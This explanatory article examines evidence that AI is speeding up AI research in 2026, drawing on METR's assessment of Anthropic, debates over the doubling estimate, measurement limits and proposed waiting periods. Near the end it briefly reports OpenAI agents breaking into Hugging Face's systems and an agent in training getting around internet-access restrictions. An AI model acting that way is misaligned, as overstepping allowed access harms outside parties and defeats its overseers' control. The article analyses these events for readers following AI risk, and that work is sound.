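Anthropic's R&D Automation Index is meant to cover the company's AI research as a whole. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The share had been under 1% in February. People still supervise the work Claude leads, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who was leading, so the speed of the rise is more informative than the exact share.

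OpenAI, which uses a target instead of an index, announced in September that it had reached its target of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The news site Help Net Security reported that people still had to step in on over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. OpenAI's next goal is an AI researcher by March 2028.

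AI agents can also do the engineering for a study without getting the research right. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected the agents' results in both cases. Two cases is a very small sample, and stronger models have come out since.

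Scientists' use of Claude suggests the same. Anthropic sorted 207,000 research sessions from August and September 2026 by type of work. The table compares some of the results, reported in IT之家's *Anthropic 揭秘科学家用 Claude 都干啥*, with how researchers spend their time.

| Kind of work | Share of researchers' time | Share of Claude research sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Analysing data | 27.6% | 33.7% |
| Writing and communicating | 16% | 32% |
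| Collecting data | 28.6% | 11.5% |
| Forming ideas and hypotheses | 7.1% | 4.2% |

Research sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, cover all the sciences, and many kinds of data have to come from a laboratory or a hospital. AI researchers have fewer such obstacles. They make up 1.2% of the world's researchers but account for 15.2% of these sessions.

### Why a large share can bring a small speed-up

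Suppose researchers spend 30% of their time writing code, and AI does 80% of that work for them. They save 24% of their hours and work about 1.3 times as fast. If they spend a third of the saved time checking the AI's code, they work only about 1.2 times as fast. Even if AI wrote all their code instantly and perfectly, they would work only about 1.4 times as fast, because the other 70% of their work would take as long as before.

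The share of research work that AI does can also understate its contribution. One Anthropic researcher told METR that the company was finding promising directions because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". Nobody would have tried most of those ideas by hand, so a count of the work AI took over leaves them out. Researchers have to measure directly how much faster research goes with AI.

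### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's staff tried to do this between 12 August and 29 October 2026. They worked at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

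On 5 November 2026, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, rose before and after October 2025.

| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, when it released Claude Opus 5.5 in September | At least 1.5 times |
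| Anthropic, when it released Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times |
| METR, with unreleased models added | 1.9 times (95% range 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, under other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR, with models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, possibly 1.3 or 3 |

The first figure is from Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, and the second is from Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The rise from 1.5 to 1.9 does not show that progress sped up further during the autumn. METR's figure is higher than the one for Haiku 5.5 because it includes newer models.

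METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, while other causes had probably mattered a good deal in late 2025. Staff told METR that AI mostly assists people and rarely makes fully autonomous contributions, though there were signs that this would soon change.

Readers have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints a reply in which the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing the causes of the speed-up could give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster. That is a plausible reason, but without the evidence outsiders cannot check the 80%,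 the most important figure for judging the feedback loop. METR thought that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

### Is the doubling real?

Earlier in the year, Claude Mythos did unusually well on tests of agentic coding, in which a model programs by itself for long periods. Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* listed the main alternative explanations. The result might have been a fluke, Anthropic might have been catching up after a slow period, or it might have trained a much larger model than usual. Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggested that it was about five times as large, and nobody can repeat a fivefold jump in size every few months.

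Ord later used the point about size to dispute METR's figure. He argued that if the larger training run gave Mythos a one-off gain, the remaining scores show progress only about 1.4 times as fast as before. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* calls this the strongest objection and includes a reply from the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris. He pointed out that the public scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion. METR had also seen Anthropic's figures for training compute, which Ord had not. The reply is reasonable, but it relies on evidence that readers can't see, while they can check Ord's objection themselves.

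The figure for all developers may be lower because Anthropic's earlier models were better than their scores suggested, in which case part of the later rise is not real. Or other companies may have tuned their models to the tests more than Anthropic did. Tadepalli, whose model put the returns to AI research close to the threshold, examined public data expecting to cast doubt on METR's result but ended up convinced by it.

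An earlier acceleration complicates the comparison. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) fitted several curves to past data on four measures of AI ability and tested how well each curve predicted data it hadn't been fitted to. Three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, and Epoch attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A new kind of model can speed up progress without AI helping with the research, so faster progress is not by itself evidence of a feedback loop.

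All these measures also rely on tasks that are easy to grade. METR warned that its index might exaggerate the real improvement for this reason, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 might have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast.

Anthropic nevertheless uses the doubling as a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, to define when AI has dramatically accelerated research. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company meets this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI automation is a plausible cause.

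In August Anthropic reported an acceleration factor of less than 2. METR calculated 1.97 from the company's private figures, according to 80,000 Hours. The margin of error runs from 1.5 to 2.8, which is too wide to distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the July models had already passed 2.

On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models" (filing quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). The day before, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself, though it said this assessment was uncertain.

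### Ten times the labour for twice the progress

If AI has doubled the pace, it must be making individual researchers much more than twice as productive. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, explains why step by step.

AI progress comes partly from more training compute and partly from better algorithms. If each used to supply half of the progress and only algorithms have sped up, algorithms have to improve three times as fast as before for total progress to double. Compute still supplies 0.5 times the old total rate, so algorithms have to supply 1.5 times that rate, up from 0.5. If algorithms used to supply two-thirds of the progress, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast.

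Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. In a simple model where labour and experimental compute matter equally, research output rises with the square root of labour, so doubling output takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times. Cotra therefore puts the necessary increase in labour at four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find as faster research uses them up, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more help. Her final guess is that labour must increase about tenfold, with a wide margin of error.

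In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the newest internal model made them about twelve times as productive. That was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Cotra finds the agreement with her own estimate surprisingly good. The polls support her estimate less than this agreement suggests, because she started by assuming the doubling. METR also considered the polls very weak evidence. People had answered them with little effort, and a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same amount.

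METR (2026) had also criticised an earlier staff survey, which Anthropic used in February to argue that its models could not yet automate research. METR objected to the small sample and the framing of the questions, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". It also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially long before automating all of it, which seems to be what then happened.

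Under Cotra's assumptions, a tenfold increase in labour only doubles the pace of progress, because compute becomes a bottleneck when its supply does not grow to match. Another tenfold increase in labour would therefore raise the pace by much less than tenfold.

### Longer tasks, harder measurements

METR's time horizons should provide an independent check, but METR is running out of tasks that are long enough. In May 2026 it considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its existing tasks, and an early version of Claude Mythos had already reached 16 hours. In a November METR update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

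The main obstacle is the cost of human comparison. METR establishes how long a task takes by paying skilled people to do it. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* gives the example of 50 new tasks that take 32 hours each. Having two people attempt every task would take 3,200 hours of work, and their time alone could easily cost over a million dollars.

The expert time needed for such a test rises in proportion to the length of the tasks. If the time horizon doubles every four months, so does the expert time needed to test it, and each set of human attempts takes longer to finish. The projects that matter most for deciding whether AI can do research by itself take 500 working hours, or about three months, and testing them with the same design would need 50,000 hours of expert time.

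### Are the generations getting shorter?

A runaway needs shorter rounds of improvement as well as large gains, and there is less evidence about how long the rounds take. According to METR's assessment, Anthropic finished training three unreleased models, which METR calls Model 2 (July), Model 3 (August to September) and Model 4 (September to October). That is roughly one every five or six weeks.

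Releases have come quickly too. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and two more models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. But companies can release several versions of essentially the same system, so release dates are weak evidence of how long a round takes.

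The training dates are better evidence, but they cover only a few months, and without a similar list for 2024 or 2025 we can't tell whether the interval is shrinking. They may also reflect the later, shorter stages of training. Anthropic planned to start pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data, for its next frontier model in November 2026. So the full cycle could still take many months, even while improved versions appear every few weeks.

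The doubling of the pace doesn't settle this either, because a company could double its progress by finishing rounds in half the time or by gaining twice as much from rounds of the same length. Only shorter rounds would bring it closer to a singularity in the mathematical sense, though over a year or two both would feel much the same to anyone trying to keep up with the models.

### Faster is not yet runaway

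In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson wrote that METR's findings had moved him strongly towards expecting full automation of AI research soon, but only moderately towards expecting an intelligence explosion afterwards.

His reason is that the loop has three links: a better model has to provide more research labour, the labour has to produce more research, and the research has to produce a better model. Davidson thought the evidence showed that the first link was much stronger than he had believed, but he changed his mind only slightly about the second. A doubling of the pace rules out the view that fixed compute stops AI labour from helping at all, but compute could still become a bottleneck later, and some improvements may work only at larger scales. On the third link, he suspected that new kinds of training had made progress easier for a time. Anyone who doubts that AI caused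 the acceleration has to rely on this explanation even more, because the same effort produced more progress.

METR looked for bottlenecks in algorithms, compute and data, and saw no evidence of one that would prevent further progress in the next twelve months. But its understanding changed several times during the assessment, and it was not confident in this conclusion. The absence of a bottleneck also doesn't show that the feedback loop is strong enough to keep accelerating progress.

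METR's 80% gives a rough idea of how strong the loop is now. If progress used to run at 1 unit a month and now runs at 2, and AI accounts for 80% of the extra unit, then AI contributes 0.8 of the 2 units, or 40%. In the chain reaction described earlier, AI's share of the gains equals the multiplication factor, k, once the gains have settled, so k would be about 0.4. That is below the threshold, as is Cunningham and colleagues' 0.56.

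The gains have probably not settled, so k is probably higher than the share. But for k to have reached 1 already, each round's gain would have to be two and a half times the last. If a round takes five or six weeks, an overall doubling in a year is much slower growth than that. This calculation adds work by people and work by AI as separate amounts, though in practice they are mixed together. It also describes October 2026, when people still led most of the research but AI's share was rising fast.

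Specialists disagree about how far to extrapolate. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Ryan Greenblatt, who studies AI risks, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and later said he had been seriously wrong. Both are reacting to the same report, and readers can't see most of its evidence, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two separate studies would be.

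In 2022, before any of this evidence existed, AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers about the argument that once AI does nearly all research and development, it could make technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years. The median respondent gave the argument about an even chance of being broadly correct. The question assumes that AI already does nearly all the work, so the answers are not estimates of how soon that will happen.

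### Would anyone stop?

OpenAI interrupted parts of the loop twice in 2026. In the summer it paused some of its training for two weeks after its agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. In September it paused training of its most capable models after an agent in training got around restrictions on internet access. Neither pause was meant to be permanent.

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia and President Trump disagreed. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the decision and that the delay could be extended.

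It is hard to tell how much delay this caused. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or can verify the new one, and that the company had already told investors in October about a delay of more than a month. A false statement to investors carries legal risk, so there probably was some delay. Anthropic kept releasing models in the meantime, but it paused the general release of new frontier models until it got better at detecting misuse.

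Amodei called a six-week pause "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Because they are so close, such a pause does little to stop the loop in the industry as a whole. Google's Logan Kilpatrick had said in September that his company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement". Google released its four Gemini 4 models that same autumn, so support for a slowdown evidently did not keep companies from competing.

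For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic bars its researchers from using it to make future models more capable, though they may use it for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require every leading company to wait 60 to 90 days and to let an agency extend the wait. He compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

A waiting period delays each model's help without reducing it, so it resembles the delayed neutrons that gave Fermi's team time to react more than it resembles a control rod, which lowers k. The length of the wait matters a great deal at Anthropic's recent pace. A 90-day rule would have kept Model 2, which finished training in July, out of capabilities research until October, when Model 4 was finished or nearly so. A 14-day rule would have kept it out only until late July or August.

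Researchers could still use older models while they waited, so even the longer rule would slow the loop but not stop it. Someone would also have to enforce the rule. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objected that Amodei had given no thought to controlling the officials who would hold this power, and that rules for companies with large legal teams would protect the incumbents. As of early December 2026, the wait of 60 to 90 days was still a proposal, and each company was deciding for itself when to stop and for how long.
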